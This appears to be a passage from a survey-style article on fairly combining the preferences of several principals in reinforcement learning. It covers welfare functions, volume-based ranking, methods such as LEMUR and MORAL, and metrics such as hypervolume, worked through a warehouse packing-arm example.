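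Alamdari and colleagues prefer rules that use only each principal's ranking of policies, because a ranking has no zero or unit. An agent usually has far too many policies to list and rank, so they measure volume instead of counting policies. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, they describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for one principal is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that the principal likes no better than that one.

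An arm might have one fast mode and one slow mode, with each policy defined by the share of time it spends in the fast mode. The manager wants as much fast motion as possible, and the engineer wants as little as possible. A policy that is fast 70% of the time ranks above 70% of all policies by the manager's rewards and above 30% by the engineer's. Multiplying either principal's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes neither percentage.

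A voting rule can then combine the ranks. Adding them up gives a Borda count over policies. Alamdari and colleagues' max-quantile fairness instead makes the lowest rank as high as possible, which here gives equal time to both modes. To compute it, they guess a rank $q$, find the return that each principal needs to reach it, and use linear programming to check whether one policy can give every principal the return they need. If it can, they try a higher $q$.

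Alamdari and colleagues also prove that some policy always beats at least $1/e$ of the space, about 37%, for every principal, however many principals there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of gravity. By a theorem from 1960, any flat cut through that point leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Because a return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, the policies that a principal likes exactly as much as the central one lie on such a cut. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as they point out, the central policy is chosen without regard to what anyone wants. The rule is useful because it searches for the highest $q$.

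The experiments used a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. Each principal cares about certain warehouses, and a random factor scales each principal's penalties for incidents. In one test, five principals each cared about a different warehouse. An inspector that maximised the sum of returns almost ignored one principal. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was 0.44 for maximising the sum, 0.29 for a rule that helps the worst-off first, and 0.02 for max-quantile fairness.

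The design of the test favours the ranking rules. The other methods used the raw, unequally scaled returns, while the inequality scores used returns normalised to between 0 and 1. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, helping the worst-off after normalising the returns. The result shows that ignoring differences in scale can leave somebody with very little, but it is weaker evidence that ranking by volume is better than simple normalisation.

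Ranking by volume also replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because the volume depends on how the designers describe the actions. If the control panel has two identical slow modes instead of one, slow policies make up a larger share of the solid's volume. The fairest policy under the max-quantile rule is then fast 29% of the time instead of 50%, even though the arm's abilities and everyone's preferences are the same.

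Robots like MO-Cheetah pose a further difficulty because most random policies hardly move them forward. Every competent gait would rank above nearly all policies for both teachers, so the ranks would barely distinguish one good compromise from another. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies in a problem with 243 states and leave continuous states and actions to future work.

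### Is there a true exchange rate?

Economists have long disputed whether one person's gain can be measured against another's, and these remedies raise the same question. Lionel Robbins made the sceptical case in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that observation can show what A prefers and what A would give up to get it, and the same for B, but cannot test whether A's satisfaction is greater than B's. In a 1938 comment he retold a story about a British official who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this, but he saw no scientific way to refute it. He thought that political decisions should, for ethical reasons, treat people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction.

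John Harsanyi replied to this kind of scepticism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). People compare each other's gains and losses all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, there is no good reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they feel. If they differ in upbringing or temperament, psychology can in principle help correct for it. Such comparisons can be badly wrong, but Harsanyi considered them factual judgements made on poor evidence.

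Harsanyi also proved a theorem that people sometimes cite in favour of weighted sums. If every individual and the group follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Tripling B's utility and dividing B's weight by three gives the same ranking, so the exchange rate between individuals' utilities has to come from somewhere else.

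Neither position supports using the raw Bradley–Terry scale as the exchange rate. Robbins holds that no measurement could provide one. Harsanyi would accept evidence about what each principal stands to lose, but how consistently someone labels short clips is poor evidence of that. On Robbins's view, developers can defend setting everyone's range from 0 to 1 as an openly adopted convention that gives each principal an equal say, but not as a measurement. On Harsanyi's view, the convention is a starting point that developers should depart from when they know one principal has much more at stake. Bargaining from a real fallback and ranking by volume suit Robbins's view better because they need no exchange rate, but for the same reason they cannot give extra help to someone who would suffer much more than the others.

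For the packing arm, the company can avoid most of the dispute by comparing costs in money, since it pays for both late orders and worn grippers. This works because the manager and the engineer are responsible for different parts of the same budget. A care robot serving two residents of one household has no such budget, so whoever sets its weights has to judge how much each resident's comfort should count.

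## Who chooses the compromise, and by what rule?

LEMUR leaves that judgement to the stakeholders. Training produces six unranked policies, and Adikari and colleagues expect each stakeholder to select the one that serves them best. At the warehouse, the manager would select P and the engineer would select S, but the arm can run only one policy at a time.

If the manager and the engineer take turns, with the arm alternating between their favourites, P and S, their returns average 7.5 and 5.5 respectively. Both do better if the arm runs Q on four shifts out of five and S on the fifth, which raises the averages to 7.6 and 5.8.

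Individual choice works better when people use a machine one at a time. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose an agent that starts with a default policy, watches the user's face and listens for signs of displeasure, and switches to a policy that seems to fit the user better. When somebody else takes over, the agent stores the first user's profile and loads the second's. The paper reports no experiments, but the design would suit a kitchen robot that two residents use at different hours. It does not suit the packing arm, because the engineer has to repair the grippers that wear out on the manager's shifts. An agent whose policy affects more people than its current user needs either a rule that ranks the policies or a person who chooses among them.

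### Four welfare functions

A welfare function ranks policies by how well their returns serve the principals jointly. The four most common ones are the utilitarian sum, the Nash product, the max-min rule and the generalised Gini rule:

$$\sum_i V_i, \qquad \prod_i V_i, \qquad \min_i V_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i V_{(i)}$$

The Gini rule sorts the returns from lowest to highest, so $V_{(1)}$ is the worst-off principal's return. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and decrease with $i$, so the lowest return counts most. In the table, the lower return has a weight of 2/3 and the higher one 1/3. The table uses the returns as given, but learned returns would first need a meaningful scale and zero point.

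| Policy | Returns to A and B | Sum | Product | Lower return | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13, 2 | 15 | 26 | 2 | 5.67 |
| Q | 9, 5 | 14 | 45 | 5 | 6.33 |
| R | 6, 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 6.00 |
| S | 2, 9 | 11 | 18 | 2 | 4.33 |
| T | 5, 4 | 9 | 20 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Winner | | P | Q | R | Q |

Defenders of the sum hold that a point is worth the same whoever gets it. Harsanyi supported this by imagining someone who has an equal chance of turning out to be the manager or the engineer. If that person had no aversion to risk, they would choose the policy with the highest average return, which is P.

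The Nash product depends on percentage changes in return rather than point changes. Moving from P to Q lowers the manager's return by 31% and raises the engineer's by 150%, so the product rises. Moving from Q to R lowers the manager's return by 33% and raises the engineer's by only 20%, so the product falls. Supporters of the product like that maximising it never leaves anyone with almost nothing in exchange for a modest gain elsewhere, yet doesn't require large sacrifices for small improvements.

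The max-min rule requires moving from Q to R, which takes three points from the manager to give the engineer one. Its defenders, who often cite the philosopher John Rawls, think that whoever has least has the first claim. But the rule ignores everyone else's returns, so it ranks R equally with a policy that has returns of 6 and 8. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore recommends leximin, which compares the worst-off principals first and, if they tie, the next worst-off, and so on.

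*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bases the case for the Gini rule on three requirements. A fair solution should be Pareto-optimal, treat identical users alike, and satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as long as it does not reverse their order. If the manager could give one of Q's points to the engineer, the returns would become 8 and 6. The Gini score would rise from 6.33 to 6.67 and the product from 45 to 48, but the sum would stay at 14. This is why *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects plain sums, which satisfy the first two requirements but generally fail the third.

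Someone still has to choose the weights in the Gini rule. The rule selects P if the weight on the lower return is below 4/7, Q if it is between 4/7 and 3/4, and R if it is above 3/4. With equal weights, the rule ranks policies as the sum does, and as the weight on the lowest return approaches 1, it becomes max-min.

Mixing policies again displaces R if only average returns matter. Running Q on seven of every eleven shifts and S on the other four gives each principal an average of about 6.45, which beats R under max-min. The Gini rule with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 selects the same mixture, because the mixture also scores about 6.45 under that rule and Q scores 6.33.

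### Training on a welfare function

If developers choose a rule in advance, they can train one policy to maximise it without producing the set. Umer Siddique, Abhinav Sinha and Yongcan Cao introduced such a method, FPbRL, in a 2023 workshop paper, *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It learns a vector of rewards from comparisons and trains a single policy to maximise the Gini welfare of that vector.

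In tests by Adikari and colleagues, FPbRL earned reasonable returns on a simulated task in which a robot closes a drawer, but it did not succeed at the task, and it made no progress on three other simulated tasks. FPbRL kept its own way of learning rewards in these tests, and that seems a likelier cause of its failure than its fixed welfare function, which Adikari and colleagues blame because it yields one policy instead of a set. When they replaced LEMUR's weighted sum with a Gini rule on MO-Cheetah, one of the tasks on which FPbRL made no progress, LEMUR did about as well as before, even though all six of its policies then pursued the same welfare objective and the set offered no choice of trade-offs.

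An agent has to apply a Gini rule to each principal's total return, whereas it can apply a weighted sum one step at a time. Suppose one policy gives the manager 10 points on the first step and the engineer 10 on the second, and nothing to the other person on either step. Another policy gives both of them 4 points on each step. The first policy is better for both, with returns of 10 each against 8. But if the agent applies the Gini rule at every step, the first policy scores 3.33 twice, or 6.67 in all, and the second scores 8.

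The formula that Adikari and colleagues give for LEMUR sorts the learned rewards, not the returns, so it seems open to this problem. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* avoids it by computing each objective's expected return before applying the Gini rule. The paper also criticises earlier work for maximising expected welfare, because applying the rule before averaging cannot guarantee fair treatment. That criticism holds for principals who care about long-run averages, but not for the manager with an urgent order.

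### What theory guarantees

A welfare function compares policies using learned returns, which are estimates, so errors in them can lead to a poor choice. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how poor that choice can be when an agent learns from a fixed set of comparisons and knows which party made each one. For each party, their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the party's labels reasonably well. It then scores each policy by the lowest welfare possible under these functions and selects the policy with the highest score.

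This pessimism can change the choice. Suppose the developers know the manager's returns exactly, but the engineer's return is 5 give or take 1 from Q, and 6 give or take 3 from R, because few of the labelled clips looked like R. Max-min selects R if it uses the estimates alone. With the pessimistic figures, the lowest return to either person is 4 under Q and 3 under R, so max-min selects Q.

Zhong and colleagues bound how far the welfare of the policy this method selects can fall below that of the best policy, under the sum, product and max-min rules. The bounds assume that rewards are linear in known features, that answers are honest and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the labels cover the options a good policy would choose. More labels on other options would not make up for missing coverage.

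The number of labels needed depends on the number of parties, the data's coverage, and how much structure the parties' rewards share. With 100 features and ten parties, learning each party's reward separately means estimating 1,000 numbers. If all the rewards depend on three shared combinations of the features, about 330 numbers are enough, 300 to define the combinations and three for each party. The error in such models typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

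The choice of rule also affects how much welfare an agent loses while it learns and how long planning takes. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error, and proves bounds on regret, the total welfare lost during learning. The bound grows with the number of principals for the Nash product but not for max-min. This is because errors in the estimated returns can add up when the returns are multiplied. If every estimate is off by at most 0.01, the lowest one is also off by at most 0.01, however many there are, but the product of ten returns close to 1 can be off by nearly 0.1. The Gini rule's drawback is planning time, which with the paper's method grows faster than exponentially with the number of principals.

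Sometimes no single reward function fits the parties' combined answers. Three parties might rank three settings of the arm as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options that no option beats more than half the time on average. In this example, the lottery picks each setting with probability one third.

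None of these results establishes which welfare function is right. Zhong and colleagues assume that others have already decided which parties to include, how much weight each party gets, and which preferences are admissible.

### Asking someone to compare

In MORAL, a method by Peschl and colleagues, a person chooses the compromise by comparing examples. Those comparisons determine how much weight the policy gives each reward function that MORAL has already learned from the experts' demonstrations.

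The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights $\mathbf{w}$, which must be non-negative. Initially all weights within a fixed limit are equally likely. Each answer $q_t$ then changes the distribution by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid q_1,\dots,q_n) \propto p(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid \mathbf{w})$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives $p(q_t \mid \mathbf{w})$, where each clip's score is the weighted sum of its learned rewards. The agent trains on the average weights for a while, asks another question, and updates the distribution again.

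Suppose the manager's weight can only be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the engineer gets the rest. One clip is 2 points better than another for the manager and 2 points worse for the engineer. If the person answering prefers the clip that is better for the engineer, the probabilities of the three weights become 43%, 34% and 23%, and the average weight falls from 0.4 to 0.36.

Peschl and colleagues select questions by how much of the distribution the answer would remove, whichever way it goes:

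$$\max_{(\tau_i,\tau_j)} \min\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-p(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \mathbf{w})\big],\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-p(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid \mathbf{w})\big] \Big)$$

The pair in the example scores 0.41. A pair in which one clip is 3 points better for both principals scores only 0.05, because the predicted answer is the same for every weight. However, two identical clips score 0.5, the highest possible value, even though comparing them reveals nothing. Peschl and colleagues use a simplified likelihood to approximate the distribution, and it would remove this flaw if it were also used to choose the questions.

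Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so the agent samples pairs from its own recent behaviour and keeps the best one. It can therefore only ask about trade-offs it already makes, and Peschl and colleagues warn that it may settle on weights that are only locally best.

### What the weighted sum means for behaviour

A theorem explains what training on the weighted sum does to the agent's behaviour. Let $p_i(\tau)$ be the probability that the model of expert $i$ gives to a whole sequence of states and actions $\tau$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_i)$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from that model, and it is zero when the two match. If the weights add up to 1 and training includes an entropy bonus, the best policy satisfies

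$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\tau) \,\|\, p_i(\tau)\big).$$

The agent therefore stays as close as it can to all the experts, on a weighted average. The proof is short. Each expert model makes a sequence exponentially more likely the more reward it earns, so

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \log Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over the experts leaves the logarithm of the policy unchanged and turns the rewards into their weighted sum. Minimising the result is the same as maximising the weighted reward plus the entropy bonus.

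For a single decision, the solution is a geometric average of the experts' probabilities, so one expert's strong aversion to an action works almost like a veto. If one expert takes an action half the time and the other takes it once in 10,000 times, equal weights give it a probability of about 1%, whereas an ordinary average would give 25%.

### Two grid worlds

In the first experiment, called Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid to escort six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher. The reward for using the extinguisher is handwritten, and the reward for helping people is learned from 50 artificial demonstrations. A program answers 25 questions by always choosing the run that saves more people, with time at the extinguisher breaking ties. MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. The method of Christiano and colleagues, with 1,000 answers,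 saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for the fire. The comparison is uneven because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the handwritten reward. Emergency also has only one expert, so it tests how well MORAL learns weights but not how it handles conflict between principals.

The second experiment, Delivery, does have such a conflict. The agent has 50 steps on a 16 × 16 grid to deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 tiles. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One expert demonstrates helping and the other cleaning, and both avoid the vases. Deliveries have a handwritten reward. Peschl and colleagues trained a separate policy for every combination of priorities from 1 to 3 on the three tasks, using 25 scripted answers for each policy. Most of the policies came close to the requested mix, and few were worse than another policy on every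 task. Policies with a high priority on deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward has no penalty for breaking them.

The scripted answers depended only on the proportions between tasks. A run with six deliveries, two people helped and six tiles cleaned counted the same as a run with half as many of each. The close match therefore shows that MORAL can learn a ratio, which is easier than learning how much one principal should give up for another.

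Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent by removing the delivery reward and answering 25 questions in favour of whichever run broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both experts' rewards penalised breaking them, and combining those rewards with non-negative weights cannot make breaking vases rewarding. This protection only covers behaviour on which every learned reward agrees.

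Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones made MORAL match the requested priorities much less closely, though adding more noise did less further harm. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL, which chooses its questions carefully, matched the priorities slightly better than a version that asked random questions and received perfect answers.

### Whose answers set the weights?

MORAL needs a single person to answer the comparisons, as Peschl and colleagues acknowledge. If the manager answers them, the arm will probably end up with P, and if the engineer does, with S. The answers determine how much weight each expert's values get, and MORAL learns those values from the experts' demonstrations.

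Both principals could answer, with their answers updating the same distribution over weights. Suppose they compare a clip with P's returns and a clip with S's. If each clip is chosen once, the most probable weights are those at which the two clips tie. The manager's weight is then 7/18, and training with it gives Q. If the manager answers three times as often as the engineer, the manager's most probable weight rises to 0.45, and training gives P. As with pooled labels, the principal who answers more questions has more influence.

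A third person who answers for both, such as the warehouse director, avoids this problem. The director can weigh facts that no welfare function contains, for example that the engineer's team is short of staff this winter. But the principals can read a rule before training starts, check whether the developers applied it correctly, and object to it without accusing anyone of favouritism. MORAL also turns the director's answers into a weighted sum, so no answers could lead it to R.

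### When principals expect different things

Fixed weights can fail even if everybody accepts them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show this for principals who disagree about facts as well as goals. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour.

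Splitting the cake gives both of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of it to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give them this. If Alice's weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour. At either boundary, splitting ties with giving the whole cake to one person, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.

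Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead maximise, at each step,

$$\sum_j w_j \, P_j(\text{observations so far}) \; \mathbb{E}_j[U_j].$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that principal $j$'s beliefs assigned to what the agent has seen, given the agent's actions, and $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ is the utility $j$ would expect from now on. Each principal's weight grows or shrinks according to how well that principal predicted events. The proof treats the initial weights as the probabilities that each principal's picture of the world is true. An agent unsure which picture is true updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. If the principals share the same beliefs, $P_j$ is the same for all of them, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

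The packing arm gives a similar result. The manager thinks there is an 80% chance that orders will rise next quarter, and the engineer thinks the chance is 20%. Suppose that the returns of the five policies do not depend on orders, and that the initial weights are 0.4 for the manager and 0.6 for the engineer. With fixed weights, the arm runs Q, for returns of 9 and 5. With shifting weights, the calculation is as follows:

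| Orders | Manager | Engineer | Manager's share | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 73% | P |
| Do not rise | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 14% | S |

The manager expects a return of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.8, and the engineer expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6. Both prefer this to Q.

An outsider who considers both outcomes equally likely would expect average returns of 7.5 and 5.5, the same as the principals get from wastefully alternating between P and S. The extra gain exists only in the principals' forecasts, and at least one of those forecasts is poor. The effect also accumulates, so if the manager wins three such bets in a row, his weight rises from 40% to 98% and the arm almost stops serving the engineer.

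Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. This is a demanding condition, and two people who meet it might reasonably accept the bet. The principals must also be willing to keep to the agreement after the bets are settled. An engineer who misjudged the order book still has a right to working grippers, so it would be wise to limit how far the weights can move.

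Neither LEMUR nor MORAL could apply the theorem as it stands, because both learn a score for each principal but not the principal's forecasts. When the engineer rejects a fast clip, the label does not show whether he dislikes speed or expects it to damage the joints. If he is wrong about the damage, the reward model learns his mistake as a preference.

### Is aggregation the wrong aim?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against combining preferences by any rule. One of its arguments is that people's answers may not measure what matters. Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures enjoyment but omits the claims of the copyright owners. Giving the owners a veto might be justified, but no count of users' enjoyment would produce one.

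They also doubt that people have the kind of utilities that aggregation requires. People find some of their own options incomparable, and comparing gains between people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. They argue that a single system optimising humanity's combined preferences would be computationally intractable, would run against the incentives of every developer able to build it, and would concentrate power dangerously.

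In their contractualist alternative, stakeholders negotiate standards for each kind of system, and the standards must be justifiable to all of them on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. People can often agree on such rules even if they could never agree on one scale for all outcomes. At the warehouse, the manager and the engineer might agree on a maximum load for the joints and a maximum delay for urgent orders.

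Aggregation is usually defended with Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums, but this defence is weaker than it looks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents must satisfy the theorem's axioms, and the cake example shows that its conclusion also depends on the principals sharing the same beliefs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish a procedure for making decisions from a standard of what is right, and a better reply uses this distinction. They accept that an aggregation rule can be a useful procedure, as long as nobody mistakes its output for the goal. The packing arm needs such a procedure because standards usually permit more than one policy. Suppose the principals agree that neither return may fall below 5. This rules out P, S and T but leaves Q and R, and a rule against unreasonable demands does not determine which of the two to run.

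When the parties cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms they would hypothetically agree on, or letting each party run its own system where that does little harm to others. The second option doesn't work when the parties share a single arm. The first requires a model of bargaining, such as the Nash product. Comparing the principals' complaints also requires their returns. If each principal's complaint is the shortfall from their best return, the larger complaint is 7 points under P, 4 under Q, 7 under R and 11 under S, so Q gives the least cause for complaint. This calculation compares the manager's points with the engineer's, as a welfare function does.

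The objection is most convincing about what should go into the calculation and which policies should be ruled out beforehand. It is less helpful for choosing among the policies that remain. The manager and the engineer could negotiate the limits first, observe Q and R in operation, and then accept the Nash product, or a coin toss, as a fair way to decide.

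## How are the trade-offs measured?

The manager and the engineer can choose between policies Q and R only if training has found both. Researchers therefore score the whole set of policies that a training method produces. A good set can still contain no policy that suits both principals, so researchers also need to measure how people fare under the one policy the agent runs, and how accurate the reward models used to train it are.

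### Hypervolume

The commonest score for a set is its hypervolume. Plot each policy as a point, with A's return on one axis and B's on the other. Then pick a reference point $\mathbf{z}$ that is no better than any of the policies for either principal, and draw a rectangle from $\mathbf{z}$ to each policy. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

$$HV = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{\pi} [\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{V}^{\pi}]\Big)$$

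$\Lambda$ denotes area for two principals and volume for three. If the reference point is (0, 0), P's rectangle has an area of 13 × 2 = 26. Q adds a strip 9 wide and 3 high, which has an area of 27. R and S add 6 each, bringing the total to 65. T adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside Q's.

If one set dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. Adikari and colleagues say that no other common measure guarantees this, and *PA2D-MORL* (2026) relies on hypervolume for the same reason. But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. Q and R together have a hypervolume of 51, while P and S together have 40, yet the manager would prefer P to either Q or R.

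That ranking also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−2, −2), P and S score 88 and Q and R score 85, so the order reverses. Lowering the reference point stretches the outermost rectangles, which makes extreme policies count for more. In the full set, moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−10, −10) increases the area that only P covers from 8 to 48, while the area that only Q covers stays at 9. Measured from (2, 2), the lowest return each principal gets from any of the four policies, P and S add no area.

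Researchers choose the reference point in different ways. Adikari and colleagues use one supplied with a benchmark, Hayes and colleagues used the worst return seen during training in a worked example, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it from the pooled results of all the methods under comparison. Each choice treats the methods alike but also determines how much the extremes matter, so it would be sensible to report results from more than one point.

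The scale of the rewards matters less. Tripling B's returns raises the hypervolume from 65 to 195, but it also triples the hypervolume of every other set, provided the reference point is scaled with the returns. Hypervolumes can therefore be compared within a task but not between tasks. LEMUR's hypervolume is about 11,000 on a simulated lunar lander and 49 million on MO-Cheetah, which does not show that it learned MO-Cheetah better.

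Hayes and colleagues recommend against hypervolume because its units don't correspond to anything a user values. A policy with returns of (30, 1) would add 17 to the packing arm's score even though the engineer would never accept it, while one with returns of (8, 5.5) might be the policy both principals settle on and would add only 1.

### Sparsity

Researchers often report sparsity too, which measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. The formula sorts the returns to each principal $i$ separately, writes $\tilde V_i(k)$ for the $k$-th in order, and adds up the squared gaps:

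$$SP = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \big(\tilde V_i(k) - \tilde V_i(k+1)\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of policies. A's returns from P, Q, R and S are 13, 9, 6 and 2, with gaps of 4, 3 and 4, whose squares sum to 41. B's are 9, 6, 5 and 2, with gaps of 3, 1 and 3, whose squares sum to 19. The sparsity is 60/3 = 20. A lower sparsity is better because small gaps let the principals adjust the compromise in small steps.

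Sparsity is misleading without hypervolume. Removing P lowers sparsity from 20 to 17.5, which looks like an improvement even though the manager has lost his favourite policy. Hypervolume reflects the loss, falling from 65 to 57. Six near-copies of Q would have a sparsity close to zero, and with a single policy the formula divides by zero. Adding the useless policy T would also lower sparsity, to 12.5, because it fills a gap. For this reason, *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) and *C-MORL* (2024) compute both measures only on policies that no other policy dominates.

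Changing units causes more trouble for sparsity than for hypervolume. Tripling B's returns raises sparsity from 20 to about 71, and most of the new figure comes from B's gaps. A set that reaches further in both directions also tends to have wider gaps, so better sets can look worse. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation* therefore rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 across the set before measuring the gaps. This removes the dependence on units, but also any information about how far the set reaches. The formula above then gives exactly 2 for every set of two non-dominated policies, whether P and S or Q and R.

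### Expected utility

Expected utility asks how well the set would serve somebody whose priorities are not yet known. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual version, which draws policy weights at random, lets the person pick the best policy for those weights, and averages the result:

$$EU = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\Big]$$

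If every weight on the manager between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the full set scores 8.87, and P and S alone score 8.86. Q adds almost nothing because it is the best option for only 6% of the weights, and then by a small margin. R is never the best option.

The small difference comes from assuming that people judge policies by weighted sums, but Hayes and colleagues define the measure for any distribution over utility functions. Suppose that one person in ten judges a policy by the lower of its two returns, and the rest still use weighted sums. That person gets 6 from the full set, by choosing R, but only 2 when choosing between P and S. The difference between the two sets then grows from 0.01 to 0.41, so the measured value of a compromise such as R depends on which distribution is chosen.

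A more cautious approach is to measure the worst case instead of the average. The maximal utility loss, which Hayes and colleagues also describe, is the most anyone could lose by having only this set to choose from. For P and S, the loss is 0.28 points if everyone uses weighted sums, and 4 points if someone might judge a policy by its lower return. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports the lowest weighted return a language model achieves for any of the weights tested. With the best policy for each weight, that figure is 6.45 for the full set and 6.28 for P and S.

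Expected utility and hypervolume can change at different rates. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies for a dam, one round of training almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. These percentages are not very informative, since both depend on where zero is set. When each objective stands for a principal, the random weights represent how much somebody might decide each principal should count, rather than what a user might want.

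### The best return for each principal

Adikari and colleagues base their main comparisons on a simpler figure, the highest return each teacher can get from any policy in the set. For the packing arm, this is 13 for the manager and 9 for the engineer. The figure is easy to understand, and it is the right one for a machine that people use one at a time, each with their own policy.

This measure has a serious flaw when people share the machine, because its two figures can come from different policies. P and S together score (13, 9), the same as the full set, though neither is a compromise. Their hypervolume is lower, at 40 compared with 65 for the full set. The two-figure measure is hardest on a method that trains one good compromise. If that method produced only Q, it would score (9, 5) and appear worse for both principals than a method that produced only P and S.

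Mixing policies can partly make up for the lack of a compromise policy. If the arm ran P on 7 of every 18 shifts and S on the other 11, both principals would average about 6.3. Running only P or only S leaves one of them with 2.

The figure is also biased upward because returns vary by chance. After every three training episodes, Adikari and colleagues record each teacher's highest true return from the latest nine. If a policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine is on average about 1.5 points above the mean. The two teachers' highest returns can also come from different episodes, so a single policy can appear to give both teachers more than it gives them in any one episode. This inflates every method's results, especially those of methods with erratic returns.

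Returns are hard to compare between experiments in which the teachers want different things, so for one series of tests Adikari and colleagues put each return on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the oracle. If the random policy earned the manager 1 point and the oracle earned 13, Q's 9 points would become 0.67. If the random policy earned −11, the same 9 points would become 0.83. A random policy that does very badly therefore makes every trained policy look close to the oracle.

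### Scoring the policy that runs

Once the arm runs a single policy, the other policies in the set help the people it serves only if their priorities change, when they can switch without retraining. The natural measures of a single policy are the return of the worse-off principal and a welfare score such as the Gini rule. For each set, the table shows the highest value of each measure that any policy in the set achieves, next to the measures of the whole set.

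| Measure | Question it answers | P, Q, R, S | P, S | Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | How much of the range of trade-offs does the set cover? | 65 | 40 | 51 |
| Sparsity | How wide are the gaps between policies? | 20 | 170 | 10 |
| Expected utility | How well would the set serve someone with unknown weights? | 8.87 | 8.86 | 7.13 |
| Best return for each principal | How well would A and B do with a policy each? | 13 and 9 | 13 and 9 | 9 and 6 |
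| Highest lower return | How well can one shared policy serve the worse-off principal? | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest Gini score | How well can one shared policy serve both, if the worse-off counts more? | 6.33 | 5.67 | 6.33 |

P and S score well above Q and R on expected utility but below them on both measures of a shared policy. For two people who share one conveyor belt, the last two rows matter most.

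Those rows give the results when somebody picks the best policy using the true returns. A real choice relies on learned scores and could turn out worse. Adikari and colleagues take their welfare figure from whichever run has the highest Gini score on the true utilities, so it shows only what is achievable by choosing from the set.

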